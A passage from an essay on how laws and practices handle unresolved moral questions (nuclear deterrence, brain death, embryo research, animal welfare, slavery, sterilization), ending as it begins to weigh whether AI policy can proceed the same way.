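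He then added a moral assumption that he hoped most people could accept. When a huge amount of harm and injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that this carries at most a small risk of doing something absolutely forbidden, such as deliberately killing the innocent. In an invented example, the chance of an attack that kills 50 million people is 20 percent without a threat and 1 percent with one, but retaliation would kill another 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 million without the threat and 1 million with it. By Kavka's assumption, it is right to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong, which contradicts the second premise.

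Unlike the angry man, the government does not want to do what it intends. If its intention deters the enemy, it never has occasion to retaliate. An intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, but this one also affects what the enemy does.

The same reasoning has two stranger consequences. A rational and good president would see that she ought to intend to retaliate, but also that once the enemy's missiles had landed she would have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka argues that she could therefore pledge to retaliate but could not sincerely intend to. To form the intention she ought to have, she would have to make herself a worse person, one who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. And if the leaders of the nuclear powers are already like that, it might be wrong for them to reform.

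A strict utilitarian can accept all this, and someone who thinks that only purity of will matters can reject it from the start. Kavka doubted that anyone in between could be comfortable with it.

### Bluffing, and leaving the decision open

One response is that retaliation would not be irrational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) describes the philosopher David Gauthier's view that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. On this view, a rational president could mean her threat. But if the threat failed, she would still carry it out and kill millions of people, and an argument that this is rational doesn't show that it is morally right.

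A more popular response rejects the third premise. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so a government could bluff. Kavka expected bluffing to be promising in most cases, which would make his special situation rare.

Bluffing is much harder for a government than for one person. *Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), a note in the journal *Theological Studies*, imagines a country that secretly disarms all its warheads, and questions whether thousands of people could maintain the weapons without noticing. McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) adds that even if a president were bluffing, the crews who would launch the missiles could not be, because the enemy would eventually find out. A politician in a democracy also can't campaign on a promise to bluff.

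Leaders might instead avoid deciding what they would do. McMahan tests this idea with two imaginary countries. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have moral scruples, so they have deliberately not made up their minds. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack them. Suppose Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10 percent chance and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to use its weapons, but the original objection applies only to Sinceria.

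McMahan, who opposed nuclear deterrence, concluded that its opponents had misidentified what makes it wrong. He argued that deterrence is wrong because it risks mass murder, whatever anyone intends. Citizens who support the policy accept a risk that their government will kill millions of innocent people in their name. The philosopher David Lewis, commenting on Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, also notes that forming the intention to retaliate might be too risky.

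This objection is better but no longer absolute, because McMahan grants that the risk could be justified if abandoning deterrence would have much worse consequences. So to apply his argument, people need some idea of how likely nuclear war is with and without deterrence.

### The bishops' conditional acceptance

The Catholic bishops of the United States had to give practical advice to a church that included people who built nuclear weapons, people who would launch them, and people who thought building or launching them was sinful. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter from the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, accepted the first two premises of the objection. It condemned any attack aimed at cities, even in retaliation for the destruction of American cities, and held that no one may intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence.

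The bishops then asked the US government what it intended. Officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops learned that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow and about 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. The officials agreed that if the two countries exchanged a substantial number of weapons, almost as many people would die as if they had aimed at civilians. The bishops judged that such strikes could be wrong because of the number of deaths, even if the targets were military.

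The National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" rather than calling for immediate disarmament. The bishops were following Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be acceptable as a step toward disarmament. They attached three main conditions. Deterrence could serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so plans to fight and win a long nuclear war were unacceptable. The United States could have enough weapons to deter an attack but could not seek superiority. And it had to judge each new weapon by whether it would make disarmament more or less likely.

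Critics soon accused the bishops of contradicting themselves. *Nuclear Deterrence* reduces the charge to four statements that cannot all be true:

- It is impermissible to use nuclear weapons in the way the United States threatens to.
- If it is impermissible to use them, it is impermissible to intend to use them.
- If the present policy of deterrence is permissible, it is permissible to intend to use them.
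- Some form of the present policy is permissible.

The note defends the bishops by denying the third statement. A government can make a vague threat without deciding to carry it out, and an enemy with so much to lose will not take the chance. But people who have practiced launching missiles for decades may well launch them under pressure. The note compares this to what Catholics call a proximate occasion of sin, a situation in which someone is likely to do wrong.

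McMahan argued, less charitably, that the bishops could not really have believed that intending to burn cities was as strictly forbidden as burning them. They would never have given "strictly conditioned" acceptance to the burning itself.

The bishops' position probably fails as moral theory, but it works better as a settlement. It let Catholics in the armed forces stay in their jobs and gave critics of the arms race a list of demands to make of the government. But the bishops acknowledged that they could defend it only as a temporary measure.

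### Quinlan's reply

Michael Quinlan was a Catholic British civil servant who had spent most of his career in the Ministry of Defence. In 1984, after moving to other work, he wrote a reply to the bishops in a personal capacity. *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Quinlan, 1987) starts by observing that only three basic positions are possible: using and possessing nuclear weapons are both always wrong; some uses could be right, so possession can be too; or use is always wrong but possession can still be right. He thought each position faced a difficulty that would normally be fatal, but that they can't all be false, so people have to choose the least bad.

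Quinlan took the bishops to hold the third position and called it "flawed in practice and logic." He argued that if the West believed it could never use its weapons, it would have a duty to accept defeat by any aggressor willing to use them, however brutal. Deterrence would rest on a bluff the West had publicly announced, and an enemy might eventually believe the announcement. He also wrote that "either the preparation is bogus or the renunciation is insincere," since thousands of people would have to spend their careers choosing targets and rehearsing launches while firmly resolved never to launch.

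Some readers thought the letter did not rule out a few very limited uses. Quinlan answered that if the bishops meant this, they should have said so, because the whole argument depended on it.

Quinlan himself thought some uses could be right, so he rejected or at least narrowed the first premise. He agreed that destroying cities to kill their inhabitants could never be justified. But a country might threaten strikes that would leave an aggressor unable or unwilling to continue its conquests, while trying to minimize civilian deaths. Such strikes might still kill millions. Quinlan compared this with the war against Hitler, which also killed millions of civilians and which most people think was better than letting Hitler win.

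He supported this with a thought experiment. Almost everyone would say a country should stop a tyrant's war of conquest if doing so would unintentionally kill a hundred civilians, but should not if it would kill a hundred million. So there must be a crossover point in between, and a country could plan its forces to stay below it.

Quinlan's argument is logically stronger than the bishops', but his position depends heavily on two predictions, that limited strikes would be frightening enough to deter and that a nuclear war could stay limited. He argued that escalation was far from certain, because both sides would be appalled and looking for a way to stop. The bishops had heard from former officials who thought a nuclear war was unlikely to stay limited. Quinlan readily admitted that no one had any experience on which to base a prediction.

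He also conceded that an enemy might never fully believe in the limits, and might fear that the West would attack cities in the heat of war. He noted that this fear could strengthen deterrence. So even his policy might work partly because the enemy suspects the West would not stick to it, which is uncomfortably close to what he criticized in the bishops.

Both sides rejected immediate unilateral disarmament. Quinlan's reason was that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons can't be erased. Even if every country scrapped them, a country losing a major war might build them again, and its opponent would then have no effective response. Those who favor disarmament can reply that if a weapon is too terrible to use, a country should accept having no effective response rather than commit mass murder.

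### The court that could not conclude

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Organizations of lawyers, doctors and peace campaigners had lobbied for the question. The United States and others argued that the court should decline to answer because the question was too hypothetical, but the court voted thirteen to one to give an opinion.

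The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) found no treaty or custom that specifically authorized nuclear weapons or completely banned them. The judges thought that using them was "scarcely reconcilable" with the general laws of war, which forbid attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. Britain had argued that a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The court replied that no government had specified when such a limited use would be justified, or explained why it would not escalate.

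In its central finding, the court said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war, but that it could not conclude definitively whether this would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence," when a state's survival was at stake.

Fourteen judges took part, because one seat was vacant, and they split seven to seven on this finding. The president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with a casting vote. The voting record in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) shows that the judges did not divide according to whether they thought nuclear weapons were lawful. The seven who voted against the finding included Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, who objected that the court had not gone far enough. They had also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed.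 The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, voted against it too, but he complained that if the court had no answer on the central point, it should have given no opinion at all.

The International Court of Justice said that it did not intend to pronounce on the policy of deterrence. But it said that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too, and none of the governments before the court disputed this, including those that practiced deterrence. The rule is a legal counterpart to the principle that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. The court also observed that deterrence requires a credible intention to use the weapons.

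These points explain why the judges could say so little. If a threat is lawful only when carrying it out would be lawful, the court could not judge a threat to retaliate in an extreme emergency, because it had just said that it did not know whether the retaliation would be lawful.

Deterrence also affected the International Court of Justice's view of the law. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that no one had used them in war since 1945 because states had come to regard their use as illegal. The nuclear powers replied that circumstances that might justify using them had not arisen. The court found that continued support for deterrence was hampering the emergence of a customary ban, which means that the nuclear powers' own practice had helped to prevent a rule that would have condemned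 it.

The judges unanimously agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but advisory opinions are not binding. McNeill (1997), in *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, concluded that the opinion was "not inconsistent" with American and NATO doctrine. McNeill was a senior lawyer at the US Defense Department and had argued the American case, so he had reason to read it that way, but nothing in the opinion clearly proves him wrong. Britain's current policy is to consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense, including the defense of its NATO allies, which is nearly the same wording the court used for the case it could not decide.

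### A ban that the nuclear powers have not joined

Countries without nuclear weapons tried to create the rule that the court had not found. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

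No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. They argued that the ban was incompatible with deterrence, which they said had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the legality of nuclear weapons remains unsettled for the countries that have them.

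The Catholic Church did change its answer. In December 2014 the Holy See, its central government, submitted a document to a conference in Vienna that called the possession of nuclear weapons itself immoral. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2015), a working paper that reprints the document, explains that the church saw this as less of a reversal than it appeared, because the church had accepted deterrence only as a step toward disarmament and the nuclear powers had made it a permanent part of their security policy. In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession, mentioning the danger of accidents. Two years later, in Hiroshima, he repeated that possessing them is immoral. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the ban treaty.

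The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 by 2025, and most of the reduction came in the 25 years after the Cold War. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation therefore overstates its case when it says those years brought no substantive progress toward disarmament. But the bishops' condition was that deterrence should lead to its own replacement, and a smaller arsenal still deters by threatening mass killing. The church could reasonably decide that the nuclear powers had not met this condition.

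Quinlan warned against expecting deterrence to be temporary. He thought it unlikely that either East or West would soon change enough to make it unnecessary. The Soviet Union collapsed seven years after he wrote, a greater change than he expected, but deterrence continued.

The limits on deterrence have weakened recently. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, and Britain raised the ceiling on its own arsenal in 2021. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France do not.

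Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if the very existence of the state was in danger, which is close to the emergency in which the court could not say whether nuclear use would be unlawful. In November 2024 Russia widened this to cover a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or those of Belarus. A state can lose territory without coming close to destruction, so the new wording reaches well beyond that emergency.

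### What eighty years without a nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Defenders of deterrence can cite this record as evidence that the policy has worked, whatever philosophers and judges think of it, but a dangerous policy could have produced the same record through luck.

If nuclear war had the same chance of breaking out every year, the probability of getting through 80 years without one would be the probability of getting through a single year, raised to the 80th power. With a yearly chance of 1 percent, this is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45 percent. The last column of the table shows how much the peaceful years should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought three different yearly chances equally likely.

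| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Probability of 80 years without one | How likely this yearly chance is after 80 peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 31% |
| 3% | 9% | 6% |

The record counts against the highest figure. It does much less to distinguish the other two, because 80 years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent as with 1 percent. The person in the example would still have to put the chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years at 27 percent.

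The real risk has not been constant. It was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in an ordinary month of the 1990s. The evidence is also biased, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years. People who look back will therefore always find that no such war has happened, however likely it was.

Even an exact figure would not show whether the risk was acceptable. A drunk driver who gets home safely still took a risk he should not have taken. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent amounts to an average of 500,000 deaths a year. That risk might be worth accepting if the alternative was another world war every few decades, but it would be far too high if the peace would have held anyway.

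Near-accidents give some further evidence. On January 24, 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

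On September 26, 1983, at a tense moment in the Cold War, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide within minutes what to tell his superiors. He doubted that the Americans would begin a war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

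Neither event shows how close the world came to war. An explosion in North Carolina would have been a disaster but would not necessarily have led to a nuclear exchange. If Petrov had reported an attack, others would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have shared his doubts. Defenders of deterrence can fairly say that the safeguards held both times, but in the first case the remaining safeguard was a switch, and in the second it was partly Petrov's judgment. Such events make the lowest estimates of the risk harder to believe.

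The best argument that deterrence prevented war rests on how nuclear weapons changed the reasons for starting one, not on the number of years without one. The great powers fought two world wars within a generation. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, with armies facing each other across Germany and dangerous confrontations over Berlin and Cuba, but they never went to war with each other directly. Quinlan's explanation is that in earlier wars a country could hope to win by destroying its enemy's ability to strike back. Between large nuclear powers this is impossible, so starting a war makes sense only for a leader who is sure that the other side will give in.

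Deterrence probably explains part of the peace after 1945, but both superpowers also remembered how terrible the last war had been, and neither needed the other's territory. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate. This "nuclear taboo," as she calls it, could explain why they didn't use the weapons even against countries that could not retaliate in kind. Nuclear weapons have not always prevented attacks on their owners. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested theirs. A defender of deterrence can answer that nuclear weapons kept these wars limited, but that is a weaker claim than saying that deterrence keeps the peace.

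Deterrence between rival nuclear powers is a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, since each side holds back because of what the other could do to it. It can last only while both sides keep that ability and read each other correctly. In 1980 Pope John Paul II said that nuclear weapons had probably prevented a major war, then asked whether this would always be so. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops quoted his remarks in 1983.

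## When such settlements last, and whether these four cases are a fair sample

The rules on death, embryos and animals are still in place, and so is the practice of deterrence, although people have attacked all four for decades. The table compares them, using American law for brain death and British law for embryos and animals.

| | Brain death | Embryo research | Animal welfare | Nuclear deterrence |
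|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | When is a person dead? | How much does an early embryo matter morally? | Which animals can suffer, and how much does it matter? | May a state threaten mass killing to prevent an attack? |
| What stands in for an answer | Loss of all brain functions, which doctors check with bedside tests | A 14-day limit, with licenses | Lists of protected animals, a ban on "unnecessary" suffering, and licenses | No rule, only a continuing practice |
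| Who decides | State legislatures and doctors | Parliament and a regulator | Parliament, ministers, inspectors and courts | Governments of nuclear-armed states |
| Who pays if it is wrong | Patients who are still alive, or people who die waiting for organs | Embryos, or patients whom research would have helped | Mostly animals | Civilians, including those of countries without nuclear weapons |
| Can dissenters opt out? | Yes in New Jersey, on religious grounds; partly in three other states | They can refuse to take part, but cannot stop others | People can avoid animal products; animals cannot opt out | A state can give up its own weapons, but not escape the danger |
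| How the rule changes | States amend their laws; medical societies update the tests | A new Act of Parliament | Acts and regulations | Government decisions and treaties |
| What put it under strain | Bodies that survived for years; pumps that restore circulation | Better ways of growing embryos; models made from stem cells | New evidence about crabs and octopuses; inconsistent lists | Accidents and false alarms; a ban treaty; the end of arms limits |

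Fleck points out that any citizen might one day be the patient on the ventilator or the patient who needs a heart, so citizens have reason to consider both sides of the brain death question. By contrast, people who vote on embryo research will never again be embryos, and legislators will never be in the position of the trout their laws affect.

But the risk has not always been equal. In May 1968, two years before any state recognized brain death by statute, surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had reached the hospital about 20 hours earlier with a brain hemorrhage from a fall. *Defining Death Anew* recounts that his family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972, on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated.

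### What seems to help a settlement last

A checkable test is useful because people can apply it without reopening the dispute. In 1972 Alexander Capron and Leon Kass distinguished four levels of defining death: the basic concept, general bodily standards, operational criteria, and specific tests. They wanted legislators to set only the general standards, leaving the concept to philosophers and the tests to doctors. The American definition of death roughly follows this advice.

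The ban on "unnecessary" suffering counts against this condition. It gives no precise test, yet English courts were already applying the idea in 1889. Its vagueness may have helped it survive, because judges could become stricter as opinion changed. Precision also exposes a rule to criticism. Critics could show a mismatch between the bedside tests for brain death and the law only because both are fairly exact.

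An authority that people trust can also keep a rule going. In *A bioethics for all seasons*, Chan (2015) concedes that the Warnock committee's report was not philosophically watertight, but credits its approach, including the regulator it proposed, with 30 years of mostly effective policy. Nuclear deterrence, however, has lasted more than twice as long as the British embryo law, even though no authority stands above the nuclear powers. The nearest thing to one, the International Court of Justice, couldn't decide whether using the weapons would always be unlawful.

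People may tolerate a rule more easily if they can exempt themselves from it, as some families in New Jersey can with brain death. But the rule has also lasted in most other American states, which offer no exemption. Exemptions also have critics. Morris Abram, who chaired the national commission that defended the American definition, expected the same basic rule about who is dead to apply throughout the country.

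Having time to revise a rule helps if people use it well. British legislators had about 25 years before scientists could reach the 14-day limit, and they can still review it without an emergency. The American commissioners who tried to rewrite the definition of death also had time, but they stopped in 2023 without an agreement. Their drafting committee said it would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent," meaning principles general enough to guide a law but not so fundamental that people disagree over them.

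Clinton concludes that a successful revision will need a firmer commitment to philosophical principles than the drafters made in 1980. But the later commissioners failed partly because their deeper principles conflicted, so requiring them to agree on a deeper principle might have made their task harder. Each condition here has an exception among the four cases, so none is strictly necessary.

### Whether a settlement can be neutral

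Critics can object that these rules don't leave the philosophical questions open, because each rule treats one answer as true and imposes it on everyone. A surgeon who removes a beating heart for transplant acts as if the donor is dead, and a scientist who destroys a 13-day-old embryo acts as if it is not a person.

Fleck thinks policy can avoid this, and his best example concerns free will. Some people want smokers and heavy drinkers to pay for the extra medical costs of their habits, which seems fair only if they could have chosen otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can. But to divide the costs fairly, a government would need to learn a lot about how people live, perhaps by having doctors report on their patients. Someone who believes in free will and someone who doesn't can both reject that as an invasion of privacy, so they can support the same policy despite their different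 answers to the philosophical question.

The British embryo law, by contrast, presupposes that an early embryo lacks the moral status of a child. Fleck replies that people who think embryos are persons may live by that belief but may not impose it on others. This reply works only if embryos are not persons, because leaving opponents of infanticide free not to kill infants themselves would not justify a law that allowed others to do so.

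Fleck also imagines a scientist whose laboratory is on fire and who can save either her five-year-old daughter or a tank holding a thousand frozen embryos. Even ardent opponents of abortion agree that she should save the girl, so Fleck infers that embryos have much lower moral status. This is an argument about how much embryos matter, and he had said policymakers could do without one. It is also weaker than it looks, because she might save her daughter rather than a thousand strangers, and it wouldn't follow that scientists may experiment on the strangers.

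Brain death falls between these examples. In the President's Council on Bioethics' *Meeting Transcript*, one speaker said that many colleagues who defend whole-brain death really accept it because "there's no person in there," not because the organism has stopped working as a whole. People with either view can declare the same patient dead, but people who think that nobody with a working circulation is dead can't. Fleck says the law respects these dissenters adequately because it doesn't make them donate or receive organs. He adds that doctors would still declare them dead, which is what Jahi McMath's family objected to.

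Even the choice of medical tests for death involves values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains that the main ethical norm behind these tests is to minimize false positives, in which a living person is declared dead. People who cared more about losing transplantable organs might accept a looser test.

So the objection is correct about embryos and partly correct about brain death. It doesn't show that governments should have refused to decide, because the alternatives aren't neutral either. Germany's ban, for example, puts the embryo ahead of the patients research might help. But people who defend such a rule owe dissenters a better reason than its neutrality.

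### What philosophers did on public commissions

Philosophers also helped make some of these rules. Abram's commission, usually called the President's Commission, published *Defining Death* in 1981. The commission's final report, *Summing Up*, lists the philosopher Daniel Wikler on its staff from September 1980 to August 1981.

Wikler had published a paper arguing that brain death should not count as death. In Dutchen's *A Fine Line* (2016), Wikler recalls that colleagues urged him to reconsider for the report because his view might alarm the public. He asked himself whether his highest priority was to save lives or "to get the logic straight," and chose to save lives. He joined the Commission's staff the month after the Uniform Determination of Death Act appeared, so he could affect how the Commission defended the Act but not its original wording.

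The Commission did use philosophical arguments. Brock (1995), in *Public Moral Discourse*, notes that the Commission compared the whole-brain account of death with the view that people die when they permanently lose consciousness, and gave reasons for preferring the whole-brain account. Clinton adds that the Commission considered the consciousness view coherent, but thought that this view broke too sharply with tradition and that medicine could not yet apply it reliably. The Commission went no further, to avoid losing support for the Act.

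Dan Brock was a philosopher on the Commission's staff. *Truth and consequences* (Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2023) describes his work on a report about withdrawing life support. Many commissioners believed that killing is much worse than letting someone die, and that a doctor who turns off a ventilator only lets the patient die. Brock agreed that doctors may sometimes turn off a ventilator, but he thought this argument for it was unsound. He worried that if he refuted it, the commissioners might decide that withdrawing treatment was wrong and patients would suffer, so the staff let weak arguments pass.

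That report became the Commission's most influential. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, found 36 citations to it in court cases, three of them in the Supreme Court, compared with seven for *Defining Death*. Brock still had regrets, because he thought such work could require philosophers to manipulate people and to play "fast and loose with the truth." He advised philosophers to do this work only temporarily.

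The philosopher Frances Kamm disagreed, arguing that philosophers on a commission owe its members the truth, including the problems with their views, even if the resulting policy is worse. Mitchell and colleagues don't go that far, but they think a process that regularly rewards manipulation is bad and that philosophers should try to change it from the inside. Brock's choice also depended on his being right about which policy was better. An equally confident colleague who was wrong could have used the same reasoning to protect a bad rule.

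Other public bodies have had similar experiences. The National Commission developed American principles for research on human subjects in the 1970s. According to Gray, who worked on its staff, it cared more about finding recommendations its members could accept than about justifying them rigorously. *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives* recalls that John Arras, a bioethicist who served on a later presidential commission, said such bodies find it hard to avoid "paint-by-numbers ethics." They agree on general principles that almost nobody disputes, and then recommend procedures.

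Politicians can also ignore the advice. When an expert panel of the National Institutes of Health recommended allowing scientists to create embryos for research, President Bill Clinton rejected the idea within hours. *What's the Use?* suggests the panel was still useful to him, because he could accept many of its other proposals and appear more cautious than his advisers.

Chan describes a British consultation on replacing faulty mitochondria in human eggs with a donor's. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry about 0.1 percent of a person's DNA. The consultation reports said the donor's DNA would not affect any of the child's essential characteristics. Chan calls this an overstatement, since the purpose of the replacement was to make the child healthy. Remarks at a public meeting suggested that officials played down the importance of the donor's DNA because they feared the label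 "three-parent babies." Chan supports the technique and thinks imperfect reasoning can be acceptable if it produces a better policy.

It is hard to tell how much difference philosophers have made, because much of the evidence comes from philosophers. *The marketplace of ideas* (Wilson, 2025) says that a rigorous account of how policymakers view philosophers' involvement is still missing. Even so, these examples undermine any claim that governments settled such questions without philosophical help, though they support the narrower claim that governments acted before philosophers agreed.

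### Two settlements that people now condemn

The four cases are a biased sample because they all concern questions that people still consider open. Once nearly everyone accepts an answer, a list of unresolved questions no longer includes that question or the old settlements that got it wrong. In the eighteenth century, many Americans disagreed about whether one person could own another, but almost nobody would now cite slavery as a difficult question that politicians handled sensibly.

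The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 settled their dispute over slavery for a time. Slave states wanted to count enslaved people in full in distributing seats in the House of Representatives. Opponents wanted to count none of them, since they could not vote. Ruser and Machin's *Introduction* notes that on July 12 the convention adopted the three-fifths compromise, under which each state would count three-fifths of its enslaved population. The Constitution also stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and required free states to return people who escaped.

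The Constitution's settlement on slavery met all the conditions that seem to help a rule last. It used a fraction and a date that anyone could check, and it came from a convention of respected leaders. States that opposed slavery could abolish it at home, and the Constitution could be amended. The settlement survived until the 1860s and ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. In *The Cost of Compromise and the Covenant with Death*, Finkelman uses this history to answer writers who cite the founding as proof that compromise is beneficial.

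The second example is compulsory sterilization. In the early twentieth century, many American states passed laws to prevent people they considered mentally unfit from having children. Virginia's 1924 law let an institution sterilize an inmate if its board found, after a hearing, that she or he had a hereditary mental defect. One institution chose to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whose foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her.

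In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a state that could ask its best citizens to die in war could demand a smaller sacrifice from people who already burdened it. He also compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination. Holmes accepted that Buck, her mother and her baby, Vivian, were all mentally defective, but Vivian later made her school's honor roll.

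More than 60,000 Americans were sterilized under such laws. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues note that many professionals thought the practice was ethical at the time. Virginia had a procedure, an official diagnosis, and respectable medical opinion to cite, but the procedure mainly made a terrible practice easier to carry out.

### Margalit's distinction

Avishai Margalit's *Indecent Compromise* (2006) distinguishes settlements like these from acceptable ones. He thinks people should accept many imperfect compromises for the sake of peace, but never a "rotten" one, which he defines as an agreement to establish or maintain "an inhuman regime, a regime of cruelty and humiliation."

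The sociologist Paul Starr, in *Cockroaches and Compromise*, explains that for Margalit one rotten part makes the whole agreement unjustified, just as a single cockroach spoils a bowl of soup, unlike a fly in ointment, which can be picked out. By this standard, the benefits of forming the United States could not justify the Constitution's protection of slavery.

A compromise can also be rotten because of who the other party is. Margalit's example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit counts the agreement as a compromise rather than coercion, despite Hitler's threats. He argues that coercion depends on how the person threatened understands the situation, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, never claimed that he had been coerced.

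The legal scholar Sanford Levinson allows that a rotten compromise might be defensible in the most exceptional circumstances. Commonweal finds Margalit's rule against such compromises less simple than it sounds, because Margalit treats some inhuman regimes as worse than others. Margalit thinks a compromise with Stalin was easier to accept than one with Hitler, because Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not exclude whole groups from humanity as Hitler's did.

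The distinction applies clearly to slavery. It applies less clearly to sterilization, because *Buck v. Bell* was a judgment, not an agreement, and Buck had conceded nothing. It helps least with embryos and animals. On Margalit's account, a regime is inhuman if it does not treat humans as humans. To apply that to embryo research, people would first have to decide whether an embryo is a human being in the relevant sense, which is what they disagree about. The definition does not cover the treatment of animals, however cruel.

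### Why a stable rule may still be wrong

A rule can last because the people it harms have no power to change it. The three-fifths compromise lasted partly because enslaved people could not vote and because it gave extra power to the people who enslaved them. After the census of 1790, a state received one House seat for every 33,000 people counted. Six southern states had 47 seats between them, and would have had 33 if the count had included only free people.

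Even a vote by everyone would not settle the moral question. Brock observes that it would be odd for an ethics commission to announce, after a six-to-five vote, that patients have a moral right to refuse treatment. People can reasonably choose a park by majority vote, but the case for a moral right depends on the arguments.

Defenders of practical settlements can argue that reform often came about by means other than legislators listening to better philosophers. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, described it to readers and audiences who had never seen it. Abolitionists organized petitions and campaigns, and slavery finally ended through war and a constitutional amendment.

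Testimony also mattered for sterilization. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X. The family sued that year, and the case led to federal restrictions. In 2011 Elaine Riddick told a North Carolina task force how the state had sterilized her at 14, and two years later the state voted to compensate its victims.

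This reply is right that institutions can correct a moral mistake before philosophers agree on a theory. Philosophers might not have helped anyway, since some educated people defended both practices. *Philosophers and the public policy process* (1990) considers the objection that philosophers who advise governments often serve a repressive status quo.

But reformers used theory too. Abolitionists argued from religion and natural rights, and Douglass's testimony could persuade only people who accepted that his suffering counted. Philosophers can also defend an unpopular answer before politicians will consider it. Wolff found it almost laughable that society might adopt the views on animal experiments that he had to report, but many people in 1700 would have said the same about abolishing slavery.

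Reform was also slow. The Constitution protected slavery for 78 years, and by 1860 almost four million people in the country were enslaved. Virginia repealed its sterilization law in 1974, after using it on more than 7,000 people. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

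## The argument that AI policy can do the same

A skeptic who doubts that AI policy needs philosophical answers can accept that the settlements on slavery and sterilization were terrible, because the argument doesn't require every settlement to have turned out well. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions have often had to act on philosophical questions that nobody had resolved, and the results have mostly been tolerable.
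2. Decisions about AI resemble those earlier decisions in the ways that made tolerable results possible.
3. So people can also make tolerable decisions about AI while the philosophical questions behind them remain open.
4. So nobody needs to answer those questions first, or to build AI systems that are good at answering them.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because a list of questions that are still open leaves out those that policy once settled in ways everyone now condemns. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. The last step is also a stronger claim than the one before it, and how much stronger depends on what the skeptic wants to conclude.

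### Three conclusions of different strength

A skeptic might draw any of these conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Governments and companies can make rules for AI before philosophers have answered the questions behind them.
- Philosophical work on AI deserves little money or attention compared with other work.
- AI systems themselves don't need philosophical competence, meaning the ability to reason well about philosophical questions.

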